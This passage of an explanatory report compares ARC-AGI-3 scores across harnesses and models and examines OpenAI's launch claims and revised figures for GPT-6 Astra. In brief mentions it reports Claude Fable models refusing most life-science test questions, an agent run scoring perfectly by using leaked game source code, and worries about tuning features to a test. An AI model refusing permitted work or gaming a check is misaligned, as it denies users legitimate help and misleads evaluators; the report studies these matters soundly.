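| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | 47.7 |

ARC Prize's list confirms the higher score in each pair. Faisal attributes the higher scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to Provider Adapter. The article gives only the Standard score for Fable 5.2, but its 97.7% score is so much higher that it almost certainly comes from Provider Adapter too. Only Faisal reports the Standard scores of the three newer models.

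The order of the models depends on the harness. With Provider Adapter, the two OpenAI models take the top two places and Fable 5.2 is third. In the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 is first by almost 11 points. Gemini 4 Argon is last in both, 2.5 points behind the leader with Provider Adapter and 31.4 behind in the Standard harness.

The Provider Adapter column is a weak guide to which model is best. The scores of Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon both fall within the range of GPT-6 Astra's six runs. GPT-6.2 Astra has reached the maximum, so a better model couldn't score higher.

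The Standard scores are further apart, but chance affects them too. Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra amounts to six of the 55 games. If luck varied the scores as much as possible, the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about eight points, and a lead of that size wouldn't be unusual. Fable 5.2's 18.5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is more convincing. The 7.6-point improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra could be mostly luck.

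Every model in the table scores close to 100% with Provider Adapter, so the gap in the last column is roughly 100 minus the model's Standard score. A model that already does well in the Standard harness has few points left to gain. Google's large gap therefore doesn't show that its features are the best, and Fable's small gap mainly shows that it needs the extra memory less.

We don't know why Fable 5.2 needs less. It may write fuller notes than the others, or it may work out the games so quickly that it loses less when old turns disappear. Comparing its replays of the public games with Astra's would help to distinguish these explanations, because the notes are visible there. Fable 5.2's gap is half of Astra's, which fits the theory that the Standard harness hurts Astra because OpenAI trained it to rely on private reasoning. But Google's gap is even larger than Astra's, so OpenAI's models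 aren't unusual in this respect.

### Models that still fail

Most other models remain far behind. On ARC Prize's list, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%, about what the leading models scored in the spring.

Some of these models do well on the older tests. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's best model before Astra, GPT-5.6, had a similar gap, with 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra improved only slightly on ARC-AGI-2, to 95.0%, but reached 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3.

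ARC-AGI-3 can still distinguish weak models from strong ones and, in the Standard harness, some strong models from each other. Only the best models with Provider Adapter score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them.

### How well do offline systems do?

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, under much stricter conditions than its tests of commercial models. Under its rules, entries have no internet access during the evaluation, so they can't call a model like Astra or Claude. Entrants also have to publish their code under an open licence before they receive their official private scores.

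Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in 2026 with 72.56%, according to Faisal. That is higher than Astra's score in the Standard harness, but the two scores aren't comparable. Competitors had more than seven months to design systems for this one kind of game, and they could give those systems tools and files that the Standard harness doesn't provide.

Frieder's paper describes one such system, which is based on an open model with 176 billion parameters, the numerical settings that a model learns in training. To fit the model onto a single graphics card, the system uses a version with some parts removed and much of the rest stored at low precision. It had nine hours to play the games and, in one submission, switched after six hours to a version of the model with additional training. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, above the winning 72.56%, but public and final scores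 can differ, so this doesn't mean that Frieder's system beat the winner.

The paper that won the competition's paper track was also about memory. Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model a record of everything it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code. The model doesn't have to choose what to write down, as it does in the Standard harness, or rely on a condensed version, as it does with Provider Adapter. The community leaderboard lists an agent of this kind from Fox and three colleagues at 50.2% on the public games. The entry is dated March 13, when leading models without such help still scored below 1%.

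The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. On the older ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed the 85% needed for its Grand Prize. The best, Yi-Chia Chen's, reached 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24.03% the year before. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls this the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

These results help in judging how exhausted ARC-AGI-3 is, because offline systems must solve the tasks with far less computing power. Commercial models had reached 90% on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026, and offline entries passed that score by the end of the year. On ARC-AGI-3, the offline winner is still 27 points below the best commercial result.

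### ARC-AGI-4

The ARC Prize Foundation is already working on a replacement for ARC-AGI-3. In September, it said it was looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, the ability of AI systems to improve AI systems. By December, it was calling its target the "invention gap" and planned to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, Faisal reports.

The foundation based its reasoning on AI's work in mathematics in 2026, citing OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It believes AI can now work through an open problem exhaustively once someone has stated it formally, using the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. ARC-AGI-4 is supposed to contain tasks that require a new idea.

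This will be harder to score. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has a fixed goal and a human baseline, so a program can count the moves and calculate a percentage. An invention may have no baseline, and judges may disagree about whether it is new. If the next test also takes many steps, ARC Prize will have to decide again how much a model may remember between steps.

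## Which score should count?

Both scores are valid. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models under equal conditions, while the 99.9% is closer to what OpenAI's customers can expect on tasks like these games. The argument over which kind of score should count began months before Astra's release, when ARC Prize decided to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard.

### ARC Prize's case for equal conditions

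ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to help the public judge how close the leading models are to human-level general intelligence. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes general intelligence as the ability to handle problems that a system's makers didn't prepare it for. Preparation can therefore make a score misleading, and ARC Prize worried about two kinds of preparation.

The first is preparation for particular games. Anyone can study the 25 public games and write software specifically for them. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human players' moves.

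The second is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 in general. A company might train a model on many similar games, or a developer might write a harness with advice on how to approach them. The score would rise, but the people who wrote the advice would deserve the credit, and the model would be no better at anything else.

ARC Prize compares a model taking its official test to a person entering the testing centre for the first time, with no briefing or tools. When critics blamed the low scores of March 2026 on the missing harness and basic prompt, Chollet replied that ordinary people manage new tasks without special help, The Decoder reported. He thought AGI should too. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation repeated that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

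The comparison with people has a weakness, however, because the human testers had no notepad but could still remember on turn 10 what they had been thinking on turn 9, whereas a model in the Standard harness can't unless it wrote the thought down. ARC Prize's policy is to try to follow the same procedure for people and AI, and Provider Adapter comes closer to that on memory. It isn't an exact match either, since no person remembers the colours of 4,096 cells over many turns.

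### OpenAI's case for testing models as it sells them

OpenAI argued in July that evaluators should give a model the memory it was trained with and has in ChatGPT and Codex. When ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it discarded the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI advises its customers not to do.

OpenAI also argued that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation, because every tester has to choose a prompt, a harness and API settings. It said an earlier low score on another public benchmark, which it didn't name, also came from a generic harness that dropped the reasoning.

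OpenAI had a commercial reason to raise this when it did, because Claude Opus 5 had taken the record five days earlier with almost four times Sol's score. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the argument would support more changes than OpenAI asked for. Codex also lets a model run code and open files. If evaluators should test models as companies deploy them, it isn't obvious why they should add two memory settings and leave out those tools.

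### From the July post to two published scores

ARC Prize first replied that its official scores use one standard approach, with no provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute then turned to whether the approach was the same for everyone, or whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older "OpenAI-style completions API" that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered.

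Chat Completions is OpenAI's older way of exchanging messages with a model. Many other companies accept requests in the same format, which is convenient for a tester who wants to use one program for every model.

Chollet then ruled out harnesses that developers had "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or that contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general API settings that were open to all customers and not made for ARC-AGI-3, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost. But he admitted that these settings created "a potential parity issue" between companies.

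The Decoder took this as a concession that Sol's official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet did accept the settings, but ARC Prize didn't withdraw the 7.8%.

Some coverage exaggerated the effect of the settings. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) compared Sol's 7.8% with its 38.3% and concluded that the harness raised the model's score about fivefold. But those scores are for different sets of games, and on the same games the score only tripled. The Decoder's comparison of Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% also uses scores from different sets of games.

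ARC Prize's April report had left room for publishing both scores, although doing so in September seemed to reverse its position. In the report, ARC Prize promised to test systems "served behind a general-purpose API" and said it expected the best general ideas from harnesses to end up behind such APIs. Its example was chain of thought, or having a model reason step by step, which outside researchers first applied to OpenAI's GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into o1. Compaction has a similar history. Developers used to write their own code to summarise long conversations.

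### The Duke harness

ARC Prize's main evidence against custom harnesses comes from an experiment it ran before the launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the full Public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. The same model did extremely well on some games and extremely badly on others.

ARC Prize's example is a harness from Duke University, which it tested with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models at the time:

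| Game | No harness | Duke harness |
|---|---|---|
| tr87 (a variant) | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| bp35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ARC Prize says the researchers worked with three games, and these don't include tr87, where the model scored 97.1%, or the game where it scored 0%. The Decoder nevertheless described the first as a known game and the second as unfamiliar. If the researchers hadn't seen tr87, their harness raised the model's score from zero to 97.1% on a new game, which would be evidence that harnesses can transfer. They may have seen another version of tr87, since ARC Prize calls the one it tested a variant, but ARC Prize doesn't say that they had.

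The game bp35 is also a weak example of a failure to transfer. Few human testers finished it, so the model may have failed because the game is hard.

ARC Prize concluded that a harness's success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The uneven results across the full set may support this, but the results on these two games don't. They better support ARC Prize's other conclusion, that the models could read the grids and reply in the right format, since Opus 4.6 could hardly have scored 97.1% on tr87 otherwise.

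### NVIDIA's 100%

On August 21, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system AVO had taken Claude Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The two percentages are for different games. The 30% is ARC Prize's score for Opus 5 on the 55 Semi-Private games, at high effort in the Standard harness. The 100% comes from NVIDIA's own run on the 25 public games, at a different effort setting.

NVIDIA warns in the same post that the difference doesn't measure what AVO contributed, although the post's subtitle suggests it does. NVIDIA later edited the post to clarify which games it had used.

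ARC Prize hasn't verified the result under its policy, which calls for ARC Prize to run an outside system on the Semi-Private set. NVIDIA used the official scorecard but says its results don't cover that set. Most outside teams are in the same position because, as *Schema* points out, ARC Prize doesn't release those games for general academic use.

The agent described in *Tycho* (2026) reached 100% on the public games with Opus 5 in July, before NVIDIA did.

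AVO is hard to place on either side of Chollet's line. *AVO* (March 2026) describes it as an agent that searches for better versions of a program. NVIDIA first used it to speed up code for graphics processors, in a seven-day run that explored more than 500 approaches, so the core system wasn't built for puzzle games. But NVIDIA gave AVO a new interface for ARC-AGI-3, with several ideas borrowed from the VISTA harness, which other researchers had already used on the public games. AVO is also a research project rather than a setting available to every API customer.

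NVIDIA argues that AVO's success comes from general-purpose components, including a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. That is plausible, but the company didn't test the components separately.

### How much do harnesses change scores?

GPT-5.6 Sol provides a better comparison because several teams ran it on the same 25 public games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes NOOA, an agent with a memory, a place to run code and a 50-line guide to working on the games. VISTA runs the model inside Codex and gives it pictures of the game.

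| Harness | Main additions | Sol's score, Public set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's July setup | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| NOOA | Code, memory and a short guide | 85.1% |
| VISTA | Pictures and a coding agent | 99.0% |
| Tycho | Programs that model each game | 100.0% |

The more elaborate harnesses scored at least 47 points higher than OpenAI's memory settings alone, though some of that advantage may come from the kind of preparation ARC Prize wanted to exclude.

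The public games no longer separate the best systems. In *Kepler*, Wu (2026) tested Opus 5 and Sol in another harness that models each game as a program, and 48 of the 50 game-model pairs scored 100. Wu concluded that a public score alone has "limited discriminative value". *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that these scores came from final replays after development on the same games, without the official limit on actions per level.

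A stronger model can do without this help. *Tycho* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, using Provider Adapter at max effort, completed all 183 public levels in 6,147 actions. Opus 5 needed 6,624 actions in AVO and 6,641 in Tycho. GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer model, so this isn't a controlled comparison of harnesses, but the result fits ARC Prize's prediction that general features would replace specialised ones.

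The same harness can also help one model more than another. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) studies methods that improve a harness automatically. On the public games, its full harness raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, from 21.1 to 38.2. Both scores rose by about 80%, but Opus gained twice as many points.

An improved average can hide large swings on single games. On m0r0, Terra scored 71.8 with one version of VISTA, 8.8 with another and 100 with the full harness.

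Harnesses matter on other benchmarks too, though the effects there seem smaller. One example is Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The software company LangChain raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score on it from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the prompts and the tool descriptions, according to *AI竞争焦点转向Harness* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

A 13.7-point gain can change a model's rank on many leaderboards, but Astra's 37-point gap is much larger. Like the earlier studies of retained reasoning, this comparison suggests that ARC-AGI-3 is unusually sensitive to the harness.

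### Is the Standard harness neutral?

The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, but it favours those that habitually write their conclusions into their replies. This may be one reason the models rank differently under different harnesses.

If Anthropic's API kept some of Opus 5's reasoning while OpenAI's older interface dropped Sol's, then part of Opus 5's fourfold lead in July came from ARC Prize's choice of interface. That part could be large, because rough estimates of Sol's Semi-Private score with OpenAI's settings are close to Opus 5's 30%.

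The harness also determines what a model sees. In a case study of one game, Wu found that the frames of an animation contained useful information missing from the final text grid. Sending text instead of pictures could put models with good vision at a disadvantage, but it probably didn't hold Opus 5 back much, since Opus 5 reached 100% on the public games both with pictures in VISTA and with text alone in AVO.

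Equal settings don't guarantee equal computation either. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* warns that an effort label isn't enough to show that two models used the same amount, and "high" at one company may involve much more reasoning than "high" at another. Cost is a rough check, although it also reflects each company's prices. In the Standard harness, Opus 5's run cost $20,700, Claude Fable 5.2's $21,900 and Astra's best run $26,100, so the costs differ much less than the scores.

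The neutral comparison is also incomplete. ARC Prize left out the Standard result for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort because the run completed only 30 of the 55 games.

The Standard score is still useful because its rules are the same for everyone and don't change when a company adds a feature to its API. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% under those rules, so a model can do well despite the limited memory. But a low Standard score doesn't necessarily mean a model can't work out the games.

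### Can provider features be compared across companies?

A Provider Adapter score measures a model together with its company's memory features. If one company scores higher than another, it may have the better model, or it may just be better at condensing old conversations. The score alone doesn't show which, and outsiders can't examine OpenAI's memory features because the retained reasoning and compacted history are encrypted.

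Chollet's condition that testers report the settings and cost only partly helps with this. Readers can see what a package costs and which features it uses, but not how well each feature works.

The problem could be worse for open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. If an open model's developer has no API, ARC Prize tests it through another company's service. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, argues that open models are ready for agent work but that the open standards and tools around them lag behind. So an open model might score poorly with Provider Adapter because its host offers weak memory features.

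Comparing models along with their features is reasonable for someone choosing between finished products, because customers buy the two together. This comparison is much less useful for deciding which company has trained the more capable model.

### Could a company tune a general feature to the test?

Chollet's distinction depends on why someone built a feature, and people can disagree about that even when the code is public. Soon after ARC-AGI-3 came out, the company Symbolica published results from its own harness. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the commenter lairv noted that Symbolica said the harness wasn't specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told people to read the prompts.

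Nobody outside OpenAI can settle a dispute about compaction in this way, because compaction runs on OpenAI's servers. The company could add a few lines about puzzle games to compaction's internal instructions without ARC Prize or customers noticing, though there is no sign that it did.

ARC Prize tries to limit such tuning by testing only commercial APIs that earn more than $10 million a month, because it reasons that companies with that much business have to make their models work well for many purposes. This is a sensible filter against products built only to win benchmarks, but a large company could serve its customers well and still tune a feature for a famous test.

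The results on unpublished games are better evidence. A harness that relied on tricks for the public games would probably fail on many others, as ARC Prize says the harnesses in its early experiment did. With Provider Adapter, Astra's scores on unpublished games were almost perfect. Google's models also improved greatly with that harness, so the gain doesn't depend on something hidden in OpenAI's software. As far as anyone can tell from outside, Provider Adapter is on the acceptable side of Chollet's line.

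Companies could more easily tune the model itself, as The Decoder suggested Anthropic might have done with Opus 5. No harness can rule this out, so the concern applies to both of Astra's scores and is no reason to prefer the 62.7%.

Harnesses with programming tools carry extra risks. One of Wu's runs got a perfect score only because the games' source code had leaked to the agent, and Wu declared the run invalid. In a control experiment, agents without the harness rebuilt it. ARC Prize gave Astra no programming tools in its two headline runs, so these failures are much less likely there.

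### Which score answers which question?

A buyer who wants an agent for long tasks should give more weight to the Provider Adapter score, as long as their software will use the same features, as ChatGPT and Codex already do. A developer who sends only the visible replies back to the model is working under conditions closer to those of the Standard harness.

Relying on a provider's memory also has a drawback. An agent that uses one company's model for planning and another's for programming can't share that memory between them, according to the Mozilla.ai post. The post recommends treating the provider's memory as a temporary convenience and keeping the main record elsewhere. If a buyer follows this advice, the model has to work from notes it can read, so the Standard score is more relevant.

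For a researcher, the choice depends on the experiment. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, since their scores on it are still spread out, and for tracking progress, since its results go back to March. It also makes the model write down whatever it needs to remember. ARC Prize used recorded reasoning to study failures in May, but it can't do the same with the private reasoning that Astra retains with Provider Adapter. The 99.9% is better for judging whether Astra can work out the games at all.

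A policymaker deciding whether a model needs safeguards has to know what skilled users can get it to do, and a score from a minimal harness may understate that. Sol officially scored only 7.8%, but with Tycho it got a perfect score on the public games. The Provider Adapter score is therefore the safer guide to capability, though even that may be too low for some models.

Regulators may also need a fixed measure to compare models from year to year, and the Standard harness suits that purpose better. A law that set a benchmark threshold would have to name the harness. Otherwise, if the threshold were 80% on ARC-AGI-3, it would be unclear whether Astra had reached it, because the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

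## Did Astra beat Anthropic's models?

Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time, in 15 of the 17 rows of OpenAI's launch table of benchmark results that have scores for both models. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, put Fable 5.1 ahead on launch day and the two models level six days later. The two can't be compared on ARC-AGI-3 because Fable 5.1 had no score on it.

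### What OpenAI claimed

In its launch post, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and "the best model for software engineering to date". It also said Astra was the state of the art in computer use, web browsing, cybersecurity, science and professional work. These claims imply that Astra beats Anthropic's models, but OpenAI didn't say so directly. The only model it compared with Astra by name in the main text was its own GPT-5.6 Sol.

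OpenAI's speakers seem to have done the same at the briefing. Neither Fried nor Forlini quotes anyone there comparing Astra with a Claude model. Brockman called Astra a "generational leap". According to Franzen, Clark said tests during training suggested that Astra improved on Sol by more than Sol had improved on earlier models.

Some press reports were more explicit. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra surpasses Anthropic's most advanced models, but doesn't quote anyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports a similar claim about Claude and Google's Gemini, but the sentence it quotes in support, the one about the state of the art, mentions neither. Altman came closest to a direct claim in a post on X, quoted by Tech2, where he said OpenAI believed Astra was "the best model in the world" for coding,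 science, cybersecurity, professional work and computer use.

Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 days earlier. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times described Astra as OpenAI's attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic.

### OpenAI's own table

Astra's 15 leads over Fable 5.1 include four of the five benchmarks that OpenAI charted at the top of its post. The fifth is ARC-AGI-3. Three of the four are in the table below, followed by the two benchmarks on which Fable 5.1 leads:

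| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks that span several applications | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complex work at a computer's command line | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions from many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |
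| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A weighted average of other benchmarks | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Ten of Astra's 15 leads are at least five percentage points. The other five are smaller, and chance could explain them. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks, so a lead of 2.1 points equals between one and two tasks.

Even Astra's lead on FrontierMath comes from only a few problems. All the Tier 4 scores in OpenAI's table are consistent with a test of 41 problems, which would mean Astra solved 40 and Fable 5.1 solved 36.

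The claim about software engineering is the weakest. In three of the six coding rows, at least one older Anthropic model scores higher than Astra. Claude Opus 5 scores 68.1 on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, and Astra scores 67.0. Claude Fable 5 leads by 0.2 and 0.4 points on the two versions of FrontierCode, although OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction there to write clean code and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it didn't optimise this instruction for the test. The models are practically tied in those three rows because the margins are so narrow.

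On Humanity's Last Exam, all three Claude models in the table beat Astra by more than six points. The academic table in OpenAI's Dutch version of the post looks like an older draft, and Astra's score on this test is blank there. OpenAI therefore seems to have added an unfavourable result to the final table.

### Why are so many of Fable 5.1's cells empty?

The table has no score for Fable 5.1 in 23 of its 40 rows. OpenAI explains only a few of these gaps. It left both Fable models out of three life-science tests because the models refused most of the questions.

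Some scores in the filled cells don't come from Fable 5.1 alone either. On HealthBench Professional, a healthcare test, OpenAI had Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused. The ExploitGym score comes from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards.

In the ARC-AGI-3 row, both Fable cells are blank because ARC Prize had been unable to test Fable on terms it accepted. The only Anthropic score is Opus 5's 30.2%, next to Astra's 99.9%. In a footnote, OpenAI discloses the harness behind Astra's score but not that Opus 5 ran in a different one. Opus 5 ran in the Standard harness and Astra in Provider Adapter, both at high reasoning effort. Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness at that effort, so about 45 points of the 70-point gap come from the change of harness. The remaining 25 points are still a large lead over Opus 5, but they aren't much evidence of how Astra compares with Fable 5.1.

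OpenAI's table also has no score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index. The Next Web reports that the model led that index with 70, three points above Astra. Artificial Analysis may not have published the score when OpenAI made the table.

### What did Artificial Analysis find?

On launch day, Artificial Analysis gave Astra and Sol the same rounded score, 61, on its Intelligence Index. That put Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On the Coding Agent Index, which tests a model together with a programming tool such as Codex, Astra scored two points higher than Sol. It matched Fable 5 on that index at less than half the cost per task, according to the original results that Willison quoted.

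The company then changed the Intelligence Index twice within a week. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the best models had saturated, and added two tests of professional work. AA-Briefcase consists of simulated projects that would take several weeks and involve thousands of files, and GDP.pdf consists of questions about long professional documents. It also doubled the weight of tests with unpublished questions or answers, to 40%, to make the index harder to game. Fable 5.1 still came first, with Astra second.

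The next version used a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a test of customer support in banking with AutomationBench. Now the two models tied:

| Version of the Intelligence Index | Fable 5.1 | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, at the launch | 65.7 | 61.2 | 60.9 |
| 4.3, by September 9 | 53 | 53 | 47 |

Astra caught up because the tests changed. On launch day it had done worse than Sol in several areas, including banking support, but it leads all models on AutomationBench. Which model came out better overall therefore depended on a few choices about which tests to include. Those choices don't show that Artificial Analysis favoured OpenAI, since the firm had been planning a new index for months and also added AA-Briefcase, on which Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both beat Astra.

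The individual results are more informative, and two of them support OpenAI's table. On 657 unpublished AutomationBench tasks, Artificial Analysis found that Astra met every objective without breaking a rule 41.6% of the time, compared with 32.1% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's figures were 41.4% and 31.4%. Artificial Analysis also ran every Terminal-Bench 4.0 task three times. Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, a larger lead than OpenAI reported.

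### Where did Astra get worse?

Astra did worse than Sol on some of the independent tests. One was GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's own collection of work tasks from 44 occupations. In its September 9 results, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, was about 45 points lower than Sol's. On the usual Elo scale, this means that Sol's work would beat Astra's in about 56% of comparisons.

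Astra may have stopped too early on these tasks. It took 24 turns per task on average, while Sol took 45 and Fable 5.1 took 60. The drop was about 80 points on launch day, but Artificial Analysis recalibrated the ratings the next day, so the smaller drop doesn't mean Astra improved.

Sol also kept its lead over all other models for presentation in AA-Briefcase, although Astra's analysis was better. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 68% and Sol at 72%, but OpenAI's table has Astra slightly ahead.

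The Next Web lists further launch-day declines in scientific programming and long-context reasoning. The long-context decline is surprising because scores on OpenAI's tests of very long inputs rose from 73.8% for Sol to 96.3% for Astra. Those tests measure whether a model can find particular items in a long text, which may be easier than reasoning about the whole text.

### How much did each model cost to use?

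Astra's clearest advantage over Fable 5.1 is its lower cost. OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same prices per token, but Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, while Fable 5.1 used 78,000. Both models scored 53, so Astra matched Fable 5.1 at $3.26 per task instead of $7.63. They also tied at 62 on a newer version of the Coding Agent Index, where Astra cost about 40% less.

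Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as Sol, and its lower token use makes up for only part of the difference. At max effort, a task on the Intelligence Index cost about 60% more with Astra than with Sol. A customer whose work resembles GDPval-AA could pay more for Astra and get a slightly worse result.

### OpenAI's changing figures

OpenAI changed several numbers in its launch table after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. The company first blamed a software bug for the withdrawal, then an internet outage, and finally said that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures but that it couldn't disclose it.

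By 5:20 p.m., figures for five benchmarks had changed. Several changed again over the following day or later:

| Figure | First version | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Astra, hallucination (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
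| Sol, ExploitBench on recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, coding (apparently Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The changes to Fable 5.1's mathematics score mattered most for the comparison with Anthropic. If the test has 41 problems, the score fell from 36 solved problems to 32, rose to 34 and then returned to 36. On the evening of the launch, readers saw Astra leading by almost 20 points instead of 10.

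The hallucination benchmark is an internal OpenAI test. It probably measures how often a model makes false claims about its own abilities, because OpenAI wrote that Astra is a third as likely as Sol to do this, which matches their scores of 4.2% and 12.2%. With the temporary figures, Astra would have looked almost five times better.

Four of the eight changes made Astra look better by comparison, and four made Sol or a Claude model look better, although The Next Web concluded that the changes went mostly in OpenAI's favour. The largest change did favour Astra. Five of the figures eventually returned to their original values. Of the three lasting changes, two improved Anthropic's scores, and the third added 0.2 points to Astra's.

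### The draft's 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI had also changed a figure before publication. The draft it gave reporters under embargo used the 98.6% from ARC Prize's max-effort run, and the published post used the 99.9% from its high-effort run. Forlini gives the later figure as 99.99%, probably by mistake, since ARC Prize's more exact figure is 99.95%. This revision is easier to check than the others because ARC Prize published both results on launch day.

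### Was OpenAI "benchmaxxing"?

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, suspected that the changes might involve benchmaxxing, the practice of rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. They told Forlini that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. They also criticised Astra's system card, the technical document OpenAI published with the model. For the hallucination benchmark, the card doesn't give the number of questions, so outsiders can't tell whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% is more than chance.

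OpenAI replied that it cares about getting evaluations right and had made the corrections to give its best estimate of each model's performance. It said most results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. When asked about the draft's ARC-AGI-3 score, OpenAI said such adjustments are normal because it always checks its figures before publication.

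Random variation could explain much of this, since four problems out of 41 could easily change between two runs. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced its first result for Fable 5.1 with a second, then a third, and then went back to the first. OpenAI also didn't say where each score came from. Forlini notes that companies usually take their rivals' scores from published leaderboards. If OpenAI did that here, it must have switched sources or corrected an error. HealthBench Professional was an exception, because OpenAI ran the Claude models on it itself.

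The order of the changes doesn't fit benchmaxxing well either. A company trying to maximise its scores probably wouldn't have restored the worse hallucination rate for its own model and the better mathematics score for its rival. Haste seems a more likely explanation, although Forlini's questions may also have prompted some of the reversals. Reuel and Hardy's complaint about the system card holds in either case.

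Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes. He told Forlini that the model version, its settings, the harness and the grading typically all keep changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to state what changed in the test whenever they revise a published score.

OpenAI later did something like this for one figure. It now says in a footnote that Sol scored 5.5% on the ExploitBench test of recent flaws because of a 300-turn limit, and that the model reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. OpenAI had told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers can't buy. The post has no such note for the revised mathematics or hallucination scores.

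### After Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2

By the end of November, both companies had newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither was clearly ahead on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra led by about two points with Provider Adapter, and Fable 5.2 led by 11 in the Standard harness. Artificial Analysis had also rebuilt its index again, and describes version 5.0.1 as a combination of nine tests. Its page for the original Astra lists a score of 57, which apparently comes from this new series. The increase from September's 53 isn't evidence of progress. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka warns that scores from different versions of the index can differ simply because the tests have changed.

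## Does the result support "Welcome to the AGI era"?

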